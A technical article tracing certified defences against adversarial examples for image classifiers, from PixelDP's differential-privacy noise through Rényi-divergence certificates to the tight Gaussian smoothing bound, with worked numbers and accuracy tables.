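Noise can in principle be added deeper in the network. The sensitivity of two functions in a row is at most the product of their separate sensitivities, and a ReLU does not increase sensitivity in the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm, so a defender can multiply the bounds for all the layers before the noise. But this product can be much too large, because it is exact only when the perturbation that one layer stretches most comes out in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two coordinates and leaves the second alone, and the next layer does the opposite.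 The product of their sensitivities is 4, although together they stretch every perturbation by exactly 2. After ten layers that alternate this way, the product is 1,024 and the true sensitivity is 32, so a defender who relies on the product would have to add 32 times as much noise as necessary.

Lecuyer and colleagues had no useful bound on the sensitivity of some layers. They say batch normalization, which rescales its input using statistics of the data, does not seem to allow such an analysis. Another example is image standardization, which shifts each picture to mean zero and divides it by a measure of its contrast. An attacker can lower the contrast, which makes the divisor smaller and magnifies the rest of the perturbation, so the sensitivity depends on both the picture and the attack. They removed this step from their CIFAR networks and found that the undefended network became slightly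 more accurate. They advise adding the noise early, where the sensitivity is easy to bound, and relying on the post-processing property to extend the guarantee through the rest of the network.

The post-processing property holds only if everything after the noise depends on the picture solely through the noisy values. Modern networks can easily violate this condition. Residual networks (ResNets), for example, contain skip connections, which carry the output of one layer past several others and add it back later. A skip connection that starts before the noise and ends after it would deliver clean values to the later layers. If those layers used only the clean values, the noise would give no protection, however large σ is. Skip connections that start after the noise are harmless, and all of them can start there if the noise is added directly after the first convolution.

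The fourth place for the noise is in a separate auto-encoder in front of the classifier. An auto-encoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, and researchers already used such networks to remove noise from pictures. A PixelDP auto-encoder has a noise layer near its input, where the sensitivity analysis is the same as for any other early layer. It outputs a restored picture, which an ordinary classifier then labels. The guarantee extends to the classifier's scores because the classifier only processes the output of a private procedure.

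This arrangement made the ImageNet experiments possible with limited computing resources. Lecuyer and colleagues could put the auto-encoder in front of Google's Inception-v3 without changing its structure or bounding the sensitivity of any of its layers. Avoiding those bounds matters because Inception-v3 is deep and uses batch normalization.

All four designs add noise at a single point. Random Self-Ensemble, the 2017 defence by Liu and colleagues, added it before every convolution, but Lecuyer and colleagues argue that one layer of noise is enough if its size matches the sensitivity. Later researchers again added noise at several layers, using composition theory, which gives a combined privacy guarantee for a series of private steps. Phan and colleagues used it to combine noise in the input with noise in a hidden layer. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) describes an extension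 called adaptive randomized smoothing, in which each noisy step can depend on the results of earlier ones.

### Accuracy with and without a certificate

Lecuyer and colleagues tested PixelDP on five datasets: ImageNet, CIFAR-10, MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (house numbers from street photographs). The classifiers ranged from a network with two convolutional layers for MNIST to large ResNets for CIFAR and Inception-v3 for ImageNet. They set ε = 1 and δ = 0.05 throughout and varied the amount of noise by changing L. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered test pictures for networks built to resist ℓ2 attacks, using figures from a 2018 preprint.

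| Network | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.2% | 96.3% | 95.5% | 78.6% | 77.5% |
| Built for L = 0.03 | 99.1% | 96.1% | 93.3% | 73.6% | – |
| Built for L = 0.1 | 99.1% | 92.9% | 88.1% | 66.4% | 68.3% |
| Built for L = 0.3 | 98.5% | 81.3% | 75.9% | – | 57.7% |
| Built for L = 1.0 | 78.5% | 29.8% | 51.4% | – | 37.7% |

The same noise reduces accuracy far more on some datasets than on others. At L = 0.1, accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points on MNIST, 9.2 on ImageNet and 12.2 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 figures differ between versions of the paper. The final version reports a drop of 8.5 points at L = 0.1, compared with 7.4 in the table above. At L = 1.0, it gives an accuracy of 44.3% in its table but 37.7% in its text. Since 37.7% is also the ImageNet figure at L = 1.0, the number in the text may be a copying error.

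On ImageNet, the network built for L = 0.1 has a certified accuracy of 59% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.09. The network built for L = 0.3 has a certified accuracy of 40% at a radius of 0.2. These perturbations are very small. An attacker limited to an ℓ2 length of 0.2 could change a single pixel value by 51 levels out of 255, or 1,000 values by less than 2 levels each.

More noise lowers certified accuracy at small radii and raises it at larger ones. On CIFAR-10, the network built for L = 0.03 has the highest certified accuracy up to a radius of 0.03. Beyond that, the L = 0.1 network is better, and above 0.11 the L = 0.3 network is better still. On SVHN, the L = 0.1 network certifies 73.2% at a radius of 0.1, compared with 57.5% for the L = 0.3 network. But the L = 0.1 network certifies nothing from 0.14 onwards, while the L = 0.3 network certifies 39.6% at 0.2 and 24.5% at 0.3.

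The sudden drop near 0.14 follows from the restriction on ε. With σ at about 0.25, no picture can have a certified radius above 0.145, however confident the network is. This is clearest on MNIST, where the L = 0.1 network certifies 97.2% of the digits at 0.14, nearly all that it classifies correctly, and then drops to zero. For most of these digits, the radius was limited by the Gaussian formula rather than by the network's ability to classify noisy pictures. With L = 0.3, certified accuracy on MNIST is slightly lower at 0.14 (94.4%) but is still 77.7% at 0.35.

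The choice of score also matters. The first version of the paper proposed counting how often the noisy network returned each label, as Cao and Gong had done. In the main experiments of the later versions, Lecuyer and colleagues averaged the network's scores instead. They also tried votes, giving the winning class a score of 1 on each run and every other class 0. Votes fit the same proof, since they lie between 0 and 1, and they produced higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. They push the expected scores further apart and make the sampling error easier to bound. However, votes gave slightly lower accuracy under the attacks that Lecuyer and colleagues tried.

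The noise layer barely slows training. A training step for the CIFAR-10 ResNet took at most 0.66 seconds with the layer and 0.65 seconds without it, an overhead of 1.5%. Prediction is much slower because the network has to run many times. Certifying an image typically took about 300 runs and 0.42 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for one run. For a label without a certificate, 25 runs were enough, and they took about three times as long as a single run.

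### What survived the attacks

Lecuyer and colleagues also attacked their networks, although the certificates do not depend on the results. They adapted Carlini and Wagner's method to the noise, then ran a second attack that averaged the gradient over 15 draws of noise at each of 100 steps and started 15 times from slightly different points. The second attack was a little less effective, so they reported the results of the first. They also looked for signs of hidden gradients, but accuracy fell to zero as the permitted attack grew, the attack did much better than random search, and many small steps did better than one large step.

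On ImageNet, an ℓ2 attack of size 0.4 reduced the accuracy of the undefended Inception-v3 to 14%, while the PixelDP network built for L = 0.1 stayed above 60%. At size 1.5, the undefended network misclassified every image, but the L = 0.1 network classified 32% correctly and the L = 0.3 network more than 41%.

None of these pictures had a certificate at the sizes tested. The largest radius the formula allows is about 0.145 for the L = 0.1 network and 0.43 for the L = 0.3 network. The L = 0.1 network therefore has zero certified accuracy under attacks of size 0.4, and its accuracy against the best possible attack could be anywhere from zero up to the accuracy measured in the test. The 59% at a radius of 0.09 is certified, so it does not depend on which attacks anyone tried.

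The strongest uncertified defence for CIFAR-10 at the time was the network of Madry and colleagues. They used adversarial training, which attacks each training picture at every step and teaches the network to label the altered picture correctly. On unaltered pictures, the Madry model was 87.3% accurate, and PixelDP was 88.1% accurate at L = 0.1 in the preprint. Their accuracy was also similar under ℓ2 attacks up to a size of at least 0.7. The ℓ2 comparison somewhat favours PixelDP, because Madry and colleagues had trained their network against ℓ∞ attacks, and it did better than PixelDP under those.

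Lecuyer and colleagues made a similar comparison on SVHN with the certified defence of Wong and Kolter, which also targets ℓ∞ attacks. The PixelDP network was more accurate on unaltered pictures, at 92.9% against 79.6%, partly because the noise-based method could use a much larger network. It was also more accurate under ℓ2 attacks up to a size of 0.4, but at 0.5 Wong and Kolter's network was more accurate by a few percentage points.

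A certificate also lets the operator ignore uncertain predictions, whereas the Madry model provides no proof for deciding which to ignore. In another comparison on CIFAR-10, Lecuyer and colleagues counted only the PixelDP predictions whose certified radius reached the threshold T. These were correct substantially more often than the Madry model's predictions under ℓ2 attacks of up to 1.0, well beyond the certified sizes. However, the classifier gave no answer for the remaining pictures. In the first version of the paper, between 40% and 60% of predictions had a certificate.

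## How did Rényi divergence enlarge the certificate?

Much of the looseness in PixelDP's Gaussian certificate comes from describing the noise with differential privacy, which uses a δ to cover the tails and a formula that holds only up to ε = 1. In *Second-Order Adversarial Attack and Certifiable Robustness*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) kept the Gaussian noise but described it with Rényi divergence, which averages the density ratio instead of capping it. This gives a larger certified radius for the same noise.

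### An average instead of a cap

Let P be the distribution of noisy copies of the original picture x, and Q the distribution of noisy copies of the altered picture x + v. The Rényi divergence of order α, for any α above 1, is

D_α(Q‖P) = (1/(α − 1)) ln E_P[(Q/P)^α],

where Q/P is the ratio of the two densities at a point drawn from P. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. A higher order gives more weight to the points where the ratio is large. As α approaches 1, the formula turns into the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(Q/P) over points drawn from Q. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio, which is the quantity that ε limits in (ε, 0)-differential privacy.

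For Gaussian noise that largest ratio is infinite, but the divergence is finite at every finite order. Suppose v has ℓ2 length L. Only the noise along v matters, so the problem has one dimension, with P centred at 0 and Q at L. At a point u the density ratio is exp((2uL − L²)/2σ²). Raising it to the power α and averaging over u gives exp(α(α − 1)L²/2σ²), and taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 leaves

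D_α(Q‖P) = αL² / 2σ².

The formula is exact and contains no δ.

The network then turns each noisy picture into a label. This step can't increase the Rényi divergence, just as post-processing can't weaken a differential privacy guarantee. So if p is the list of class probabilities around x and q the list around x + v, the divergence between q and p is at most αL²/2σ² for any network.

### The cheapest way to change the winner

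This limit is useful only if one knows how much divergence an attacker needs to change the predicted class. If p is the list of class probabilities around the original picture, Lemma 1 of Li and colleagues gives the smallest divergence from p that any list q with a different most likely class can have.

The q with the smallest divergence from p keeps the classes in their original order as far as possible. If a class that was less likely under p became the more likely of two under q, swapping their values in q would reduce the divergence. The top class under p must lose its lead, so the smallest change makes the top two classes tie. The other classes keep the same ratios to each other as under p. This leaves one unknown in q, and calculus gives its value.

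Suppose three classes have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α = 2. Of the distributions in which the top two classes tie, the one with the smallest Rényi divergence from the original is 0.444, 0.444 and 0.111. The third class gains a little because its share is scaled up along with those of the tied pair. The tied distribution's divergence from the original is 0.105, so a perturbation that produces less divergence cannot change the most probable class.

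For any α, the lemma gives the minimum as

−ln(1 − pA − pB + 2M), where M = ((pA^(1−α) + pB^(1−α)) / 2)^(1/(1−α)).

M is a kind of average of pA and pB that is closer to the smaller one. At α = 2 it is the harmonic mean, 0.4 in the example, and as α approaches 1 it becomes the geometric mean. If pA and pB are equal, M equals both of them, so the logarithm is zero and the attacker needs no divergence. The further apart they are, the smaller M becomes and the more divergence the attacker needs.

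### From divergence to a radius

The label is safe if the divergence that the perturbation can produce is smaller than the divergence that a change of winner requires. Setting αL²/2σ² against the lemma's minimum and solving for L gives Theorem 2. No perturbation of ℓ2 length up to L can change the most likely class if

L² ≤ sup over α > 1 of −(2σ²/α) ln(1 − pA − pB + 2M).

Every α gives a valid proof on its own, so the defender can try many values without changing the noise or the network and keep the one that gives the largest radius. PixelDP searches over pairs of ε and δ for the same purpose.

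For pA = 0.8, pB = 0.2, σ = 1 and α = 1.5, M is 0.356 and the logarithm's argument is 0.711, so the attacker needs a divergence of 0.341. Multiplying by 2/1.5 gives L² = 0.455, so the certified radius is about 0.674. This α is close to the best choice. The radius is 0.668 both at α = 2 and in the limit α → 1, but it drops to 0.546 at α = 5 and 0.410 at α = 10. The radius is proportional to σ, so the same probabilities at σ = 0.25 would give a radius of about 0.169.

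With the same two probabilities and σ = 1, PixelDP's formula certifies a radius of about 0.235 at the best ε and δ. Li and colleagues state that their radius is always larger, and support this with a simulation over many values of pA and pB rather than a proof. The simulation used the best ε and δ for PixelDP in each case, and their radius was more than twice as large when pA and pB were far apart.

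Rényi divergence does not always give a larger radius than simpler arguments. The total variation rule, which needs no α and no lemma, certifies a radius of 0.771 in this example. With two classes, the Rényi radius exceeds it only when pA is above about 0.91. Rényi divergence has the advantage for very confident predictions because its radius grows without limit as pA approaches 1, while the total variation rule can never certify more than 1.35σ and PixelDP's formula never more than 0.57σ.

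Li and colleagues compute L, a certified radius in the usual sense, which is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. They call L an "upper bound" on the size of attacks that the classifier tolerates, which can mislead readers.

### Counting votes

To apply Theorem 2, Algorithm 1 in the paper runs the network on n noisy copies of the picture and uses each label's share of the votes as an estimate of its probability. It then puts the two largest shares into the theorem's formula, searches for the best α, and returns the most frequent label together with L.

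Votes can differ a great deal from the average scores that PixelDP uses in its main experiments. If a network gives "panda" a score of 0.51 and "gibbon" 0.49 on every noisy copy, "panda" gets every vote and pA is 1, but the average scores are almost tied. The average scores can also show a wider gap than the votes, when a network is very confident on most copies and narrowly wrong on the others. Lecuyer and colleagues had found that votes raised PixelDP's certified accuracy too, so some of the advantage that Li and colleagues report over PixelDP may come from the votes instead of the divergence. The simulation avoids this problem because it gives both formulas the same probabilities.

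To allow for sampling error, Li and colleagues used the ends of 95% confidence intervals for pA and pB. They also say that a single run is enough if an operator wants the label without the radius. This is only loosely true, because the theorem protects the most likely label, and one run returns that label with probability pA. In the example above, one run in five would return the other label even without an attack.

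The procedure works with any classifier, so Li and colleagues could change how the network was trained. They used stability training, which adds a loss term that penalizes differences between the network's outputs with and without noise, and named the result STN.

### Certified accuracy on three datasets

On MNIST with σ = 0.7, the certificates of Li and colleagues guarantee at least 51% accuracy against any ℓ2 attack smaller than 1.4, which is twice σ. In the two-class case, Theorem 2 certifies this radius only when about 99.3% of the noisy copies receive the same label. The result therefore depends on the network giving the same label to nearly all noisy copies of each digit in half the test set, under noise that covers much of the range from black to white.

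As in PixelDP, adding more noise lowers certified accuracy at small radii but allows certificates at larger radii. Li and colleagues plotted their certified accuracy against PixelDP's, using the best ε and δ for PixelDP, and theirs was higher throughout. They found the same on ImageNet.

Li and colleagues also compared STN with a stronger version of Wong and Kolter's convex method, which Wong, Schmidt and colleagues published in 2018 as *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*. That method trains either a single network or a cascade, a sequence of robust networks used together. The table gives the figures that Li and colleagues reported. They list the CIFAR-10 radius as 36.00 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is 0.14 on a scale of 0 to 1.

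| Method | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, certified at 1.58 | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, certified at 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex method, single network | 88.2% | 43.5% | 61.2% | 53.0% |
| Convex method, cascade | 81.4% | 74.6% | 68.8% | 58.7% |
| STN | 98.9% | 69.0% | 80.5% | 65.6% |

On CIFAR-10, STN is ahead in both columns. On MNIST, the cascade certifies more digits but misclassifies almost a fifth of unaltered digits, compared with about 1% for STN. Wong and colleagues train for one chosen attack size, which Li and colleagues argue is why accuracy on unaltered pictures falls so sharply when that size is large. The convex method's certificate is slightly stronger than STN's because it is proved outright, while STN's depends on sampled votes.

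The 69.0% in the table seems inconsistent with the 51% quoted above. For one network and one noise level, certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows, so it cannot be 51% just below 1.4 and 69.0% at 1.58. The table does not give σ, and its MNIST figure most likely comes from a different setting. The 51% is safer to quote because its noise level is known.

### Accuracy under attack

The first version of the paper presented an attack before the certificate. Adversarial training, as in the Madry model, tends to make the loss flat around each picture, so the gradient there is of little use to an attacker. Li and colleagues instead looked for the direction in which the loss curves upwards most steeply. They approximated it by averaging gradients at random points nearby, which is the same calculation as expectation over transformation with Gaussian noise. Against ℓ2 perturbations on MNIST,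 this attack reduced the Madry model's accuracy below that of ordinary networks. They concluded that any defence without a certificate might be broken by a new attack.

In the final version, published at NeurIPS in 2019, Li and colleagues ran the same kind of averaged attack on their own defence. The attacker knew σ and averaged each gradient over several draws of the noise. Li and colleagues used σ = 0.7 on MNIST and 0.39 on CIFAR-10, and compared STN with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean pictures against robustness.

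STN was slightly less accurate than TRADES under small attacks and more accurate under large ones, especially in the ℓ2 norm. The noise lowers accuracy somewhat at every attack size, and its benefit outweighs that loss only under larger attacks. Without noise at prediction time (σ = 0), the same training left the network vulnerable, so the training alone did not produce the robustness. STN also took much less computation to train, because TRADES has to construct adversarial examples throughout training.

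Li and colleagues ran two further tests for gradient masking. They transferred adversarial examples built against the Madry model to both defences, and on STN they also tried the boundary attack, which uses only predicted labels, not gradients. The boundary attack did little damage, but they treat this as only a sanity check because earlier work had found such attacks ineffective against randomized networks in general.

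The accuracy measured under attack was well above the certified accuracy. Li and colleagues suggested that their radius might not be tight or that stronger attacks might yet appear, and thought both possibilities worth pursuing. Cohen and colleagues soon proved a tight bound, which showed that the loose radius explained at least part of the gap.

### A bound on average error

At about the same time, Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019) used Rényi divergence for a different purpose in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*. They studied a network that adds noise once and returns the resulting label without taking a vote, so the same picture can receive different labels on different runs. They asked how much its error rate, averaged over all pictures the classifier might meet, can rise under attack. Their theory covers noise from the exponential family, a broad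 class of distributions that includes the Gaussian.

For Gaussian noise in the picture and attacks of ℓ2 length up to L, their bound is

error under attack − ordinary error ≤ 1 − e^(−L²/2σ²) · E[e^(−H(x))].

H(x) is the Shannon entropy of the labels that the noisy network gives x. It is zero if the network always returns the same label and largest if every class is equally likely. The exponent L²/2σ² is the limit of the Rényi divergence between the two noise distributions as α approaches 1.

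This bound is loose when the network is often unsure. The proof bounds the rise in error by the probability that a run on the attacked picture and an independent run on the original give different labels, which can happen even without an attack. For a network that labels every picture 90% one way and 10% another, the bound allows the error to rise by 28 percentage points even at L = 0, where the true rise is zero.

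Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, added two bounds without this defect. By the simpler one, the error rises by at most the total variation distance between the noise clouds. The other multiplies instead of adding:

error under attack ≤ (e^(αL²/2σ²) × ordinary error)^((α−1)/α).

The multiplicative bound is tighter than the total variation bound for accurate networks. If the ordinary error is 5% and the attack has length σ, the total variation bound limits the error under attack to 43%, while the multiplicative bound at its best α, about 2.4, limits it to 35%.

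On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues report a network with over 82% accuracy and a guaranteed accuracy of 45% against ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5. Their pixels run from −1 to 1, so this size equals 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1. The total variation bound alone gives nearly the same guarantee. If σ is also 0.5 on their scale, the total variation distance is 0.383, so an accuracy of 82.4% cannot fall below 44.1%.

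The 2019 experiments also measured accuracy under attack, with gradients averaged over 80 draws of noise. A network with σ = 0.16, on a scale of 0 to 1, matched the Madry model on clean images (87.6% versus 87.3%). It was more accurate under an ℓ∞ attack (56.6% versus 45.6%) and under Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack (51.2% versus 46.8%). Pinot and colleagues concede that many more draws would lower the accuracy under attack, though never below the proven bound.

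An average bound and a certificate for one picture serve different purposes. Suppose there are only two classes, an attack has length σ, and a network correctly labels 90% of the noisy copies of one picture and 60% of the noisy copies of another. The randomized classifier's error can rise from 10% to at most 48.3% on the first picture, and from 40% to at most 78.3% on the second. The smoothed classifier still gets the first picture right every time, but it may get the second wrong every time. An operator can use the certificate to tell which of the two predictions to trust, but computing it requires many runs on each picture. The average bound requires only the noise level and the ordinary error rate, but it gives no information about any particular picture.

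The two guarantees share their mathematics. In the 2021 paper, Pinot and colleagues show that if the classifier returns the most probable label instead of a random one, limits on total variation or Rényi divergence also guarantee that this label stays the same. For total variation, this gives the familiar rule about the gap between the top two classes. Their Rényi condition is weaker than Theorem 2. With pA = 0.8, pB = 0.2 and σ = 1, it certifies a radius of 0.547, compared with 0.674 for Theorem 2. Like PixelDP, their condition bounds the fall in the top class's probability and the rise in the runner-up's separately, and assumes the worst case for both. Lemma 1 instead applies a single divergence limit to both changes together.

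## How far did the early bounds fall short of the tight bound of 2019?

For the same network, noise and votes, PixelDP's formula certifies roughly a quarter of the tight radius that Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019, and the Rényi formula of Li and colleagues certifies about four fifths. The 2019 formula is also the simplest of the three:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

With two classes, pB is 1 − pA and the formula reduces to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). A standard normal variable falls below 0.842 with probability 0.8, so a classifier with pA = 0.8 and σ = 1 has a certified radius of 0.842. The theorem holds for every base classifier, even a random one. It also holds if the defender replaces pA with a lower bound and pB with an upper bound, which is necessary when the defender estimates them from sampled votes.

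### The worst classifier is a straight cut

The proof for two classes uses the coloured sheet again. Suppose that blue regions cover a share pA of the noise around x. Many colourings satisfy this condition, and for a given perturbation v, the guarantee has to hold for the one that leaves the least blue under the noise around x + v.

Let u be the distance of a point from x, measured in the direction of v. The Rényi calculation uses the ratio of the shifted noise's density to the original noise's density, which depends only on u and increases with it. In the worst colouring, the blue points are therefore those with the smallest ratio, which lie farthest in the direction opposite to the attack. Every point with u ≤ σΦ⁻¹(pA) is blue, and the rest are red. The blue region is a half-space, H, whose border is perpendicular to v.

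To see that no other colouring is worse, let S be any blue region that also has probability pA around x. Since S and H have the same probability around x, so do the part of S outside H and the part of H outside S. Let t be the density ratio on the border of H. The ratio is above t outside H and at most t inside it. Moving the noise from x to x + v therefore multiplies the probability of the first part by at least t and that of the second by at most t, so S ends up with at least as much probability around x + v as H does. This argument is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, published in 1933 to find the best test for deciding between two hypotheses.

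The probability of H around x + v is easy to calculate. Its border lies σΦ⁻¹(pA) away from x, and x + v is closer to it by ‖v‖₂, so

P(blue around x + v) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖v‖₂/σ).

The right-hand side exceeds one half exactly when ‖v‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(pA), which proves the theorem for two classes. With pA = 0.90, σ = 0.5 and a perturbation of length 0.5, the blue share can fall to 61.1% at worst. The total variation argument gave a lower bound of 51.7%.

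With more than two classes, the worst case has two parallel borders. The top class occupies the half-space facing away from the attack, the runner-up occupies a half-space of probability pB on the opposite side, and the other classes fill the strip between them. When the attack shifts the noise by v, the top class's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖v‖₂/σ) and the runner-up's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖v‖₂/σ). The two probabilities are equal when ‖v‖₂ = R.

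The proof concerns votes, whereas PixelDP's main experiments used average scores. Cohen et al. point out in a footnote that Levine et al. and Salman et al. extended the result to average scores later in 2019. They showed that, for any score between 0 and 1, Φ⁻¹ of the average score changes by at most ‖v‖₂/σ. The formula for R therefore holds with the two highest average scores in place of pA and pB.

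### In what sense the bound is tight

The half-space classifier has exactly the observed pA and pB, so it could be the base classifier. Because the noise is the same in all directions, one can turn the half-space to face any perturbation without changing these probabilities. If the perturbation is longer than R, the smoothed label then changes. A formula that uses only pA and pB therefore cannot guarantee a larger radius, or even extend the guarantee to longer perturbations in selected directions.

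For a two-class linear classifier, the certificate is exact in a stronger sense. Smoothing does not change the classifier's labels, and R equals the distance from x to the decision boundary, so some perturbation slightly larger than R always changes the label.

Other classifiers can be much more robust than their certificates guarantee. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a single input number and σ = 1. The base classifier outputs "red" between −0.613 and 0.613 and "blue" everywhere else. At x = 0, the noisy input is classified as "blue" 54% of the time, which gives a certified radius of R = 0.1. The probability of "red" is highest at this point, where the noise is centred on the red interval, and it is still only 46%. The smoothed classifier therefore outputs "blue" for every input, and no perturbation can change its label. The same construction works for any certified radius, however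 close to zero.

A larger certificate for such a classifier would require knowing more about it than pA and pB. The early bounds could have been larger using those two probabilities alone, but their proofs were too loose.

### Three formulas in one notation

Cohen and colleagues rewrote both earlier guarantees in terms of pA, pB and σ. For PixelDP, they solved the robustness condition for the largest δ it allows and inserted that δ into the standard formula for Gaussian noise:

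R = max over ε of σε / √(2 ln(1.25/δ)), where δ = (pA − e^(2ε) pB) / (1 + e^ε) and 0 < ε ≤ 1.

Only values of ε that make δ positive count. For the Rényi bound, the result is the formula in Theorem 2 of Li and colleagues, except that the appendix misprints the outer exponent in M as 1 − α instead of 1/(1 − α).

The table gives the three radii for σ = 1, calculated from the correct formulas. All three are proportional to the noise level σ.

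| pA | pB | PixelDP (2018) | Rényi divergence (2018) | Tight bound (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.106 | 0.326 | 0.389 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.235 | 0.674 | 0.842 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.390 | 1.032 | 1.282 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.555 | 1.908 | 2.326 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.569 | 2.576 | 3.090 |

The values in PixelDP's column barely increase after pA = 0.99, where they are close to the ceiling of about 0.57σ that the limit on ε imposes. The other two columns have no such ceiling.

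The formula makes a practical difference at small radii too. The PixelDP networks built for L = 0.1 have a noise level of about 0.25. With two classes, PixelDP's formula certifies a radius of 0.14 for such a network only if pA is at least 98.8%, while the tight formula requires only 71%.

### What the Rényi proof gives away

The Rényi radius is about 80% of the tight radius when the two classes are nearly tied, 82% at pA = 0.99 and 84% at pA = 0.9999. The ratio approaches 100% as pA approaches 1, but slowly, and is still only 88% when the network misclassifies one noisy copy in ten billion.

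This loss arises when the network turns noisy pictures into labels. The proof uses the fact that this step cannot increase the Rényi divergence, but allows for the case where the divergence stays the same. When the labels divide the space into two half-spaces, the divergence always decreases, because the density ratio varies within each half and giving every point in a half the same label discards that variation.

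Suppose pA = 0.8, pB = 0.2 and σ = 1, and the perturbation has the tight radius, 0.842. The Rényi divergence of order α = 1.5 between the noise distributions around the original and perturbed inputs is then 0.531. At this radius, the worst half-space classifier gives the two labels equal probability, but the divergence between its original and perturbed label probabilities is only 0.341, about a third lower. The Rényi certificate ends at 0.674 because the divergence between the noise distributions reaches 0.341 there. At that distance, the worst half-space classifier still gives the original label 56.7% of the time.

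No choice of α makes the bound tight. A Rényi divergence of any order reduces the whole pattern of density ratios to one number, and some patterns with the same number would be worse for the defender than shifted Gaussian noise. The bound has to hold for those patterns too, whereas the half-space proof uses the Gaussian pattern itself.

### Where PixelDP's accounting lost the most

PixelDP loses radius in two places. One is the standard formula for the δ of Gaussian noise, which overstates how easily an observer can tell the two clouds apart. At PixelDP's usual setting of ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, it prescribes noise with a σ of 2.54 times the sensitivity. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, state the exact value. If s = ‖v‖₂/σ is the shift of the noise in standard deviations, the smallest valid δ for each ε is

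δ = Φ(−ε/s + s/2) − e^ε Φ(−ε/s − s/2).

With σ at 2.54 times the sensitivity and ε = 1, the formula gives δ = 0.05, over 40 times the exact value of 0.0011. Achieving δ = 0.05 requires a σ of only 1.33 times the sensitivity, about half the noise. The exact expression also has no upper limit on ε. It was available before the tight bound of 2019, since Dong and colleagues credit it to a work from 2018.

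Inserting the exact δ into PixelDP's robustness condition raises the radius from 0.235 to 0.771 when pA = 0.8 and pB = 0.2, and from 0.555 to 1.32 when pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01. The best ε in both cases is zero or very close to it, so these are the radii of the total variation rule. Both radii are still below the tight values of 0.842 and 2.326.

The rest of the loss comes from how Lecuyer and colleagues bounded the fall of the top class. Let qA be the probability of the top class around x + v. They applied the definition of differential privacy to the event that the network returns the top class, which gives

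qA ≥ (pA − δ) / e^ε.

The definition also covers the opposite event, that the network returns some other label. Applied to that event, it gives

qA ≥ 1 − δ − e^ε(1 − pA).

If the network is confident, the opposite event, a vote for any other class, is rare, and multiplying its small probability by e^ε weakens the bound less than dividing the large probability by e^ε. Consider pA = 0.8, σ = 1 and a perturbation of length 0.842, with ε = 0.354 and its exact δ of 0.215. PixelDP's inequality guarantees only that qA is at least 0.41, while the inequality for the opposite event guarantees 0.50. With two classes, 0.50 is a tie, so the second inequality certifies every shorter perturbation and recovers the tight radius. Differential privacy could therefore have given the tight result with the same noise and the same votes.

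For pA = 0.99, recovering the tight radius requires ε ≈ 2.71 and δ ≈ 0.35. Privacy researchers would have no reason to consider such values, because they would protect almost nobody. Dong and colleagues describe a shift of one standard deviation as borderline private and a shift of three as basically non-private. Yet a smoothed classifier with pA = 0.999 keeps its label under any shift of up to 3.09 standard deviations. A certificate requires only that the top class stay ahead of the others, whereas privacy requires that an observer learn almost nothing from the output. The restriction to ε ≤ 1 therefore matters little in most privacy work but greatly reduces the certified radius.

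### The exact curve for Gaussian noise

Choosing a suitable ε for each event amounts to using a whole curve instead of a single pair of numbers. Dong and colleagues made this curve the definition of a new form of privacy, f-differential privacy. An observer sees one noisy output and has to decide whether it came from the original database or the altered one. There are two ways to be wrong: a false alarm, which mistakes the original for the altered version, and a miss, which mistakes the altered version for the original. For every false alarm rate a, some best strategy has the lowest possible miss rate, and the trade-off curve records that rate. For Gaussian noise shifted by s standard deviations, it is

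lowest miss rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − s).

Now let the network play the observer, so that the top class counts as "original" and any other label as "altered". Its false alarm rate is 1 − pA and its miss rate is qA. Since no observer can do better than the curve,

qA ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖v‖₂/σ).

This is the half-space inequality again. The agreement is no coincidence, because the Neyman–Pearson lemma supplies the best strategy in both proofs.

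Each pair of ε and its exact δ corresponds to two straight lines that touch the curve from below. Together, the pairs determine the whole curve, but any one of them describes it well only near the points where its lines touch. Dong and colleagues warn against "premature summarization", which reduces the curve to a few numbers before the analysis is complete. They also use a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell to show that the trade-off curve is the most informative measure of its kind. Any Rényi divergence between two distributions can be calculated from their curve. But unlike the curve, Rényi divergence ranks some pairs of distributions as easier or harder to tell apart even when no processing could turn one pair into the other.

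Dong and colleagues posted their paper three months after Cohen and colleagues posted theirs, and did not mention robustness to adversarial examples among its applications.

### Certificates for several noisy steps

*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024), co-written by PixelDP's first author, Mathias Lécuyer, made the connection explicit. It proves a general robustness condition for any trade-off curve. For the Gaussian curve, this condition gives the formula for R that Cohen and colleagues had found.

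Researchers returned to differential privacy because it has rules for combining several noisy steps, whereas the half-space proof covers a single step with a fixed noise level. A classifier might, for example, process a noisy copy of the picture, use the result to select the parts that matter, and then process a new noisy copy of those parts. Earlier attempts to adapt the noise to each test picture often lacked a valid proof, since an attacker who changes the picture may also change the noise it receives.

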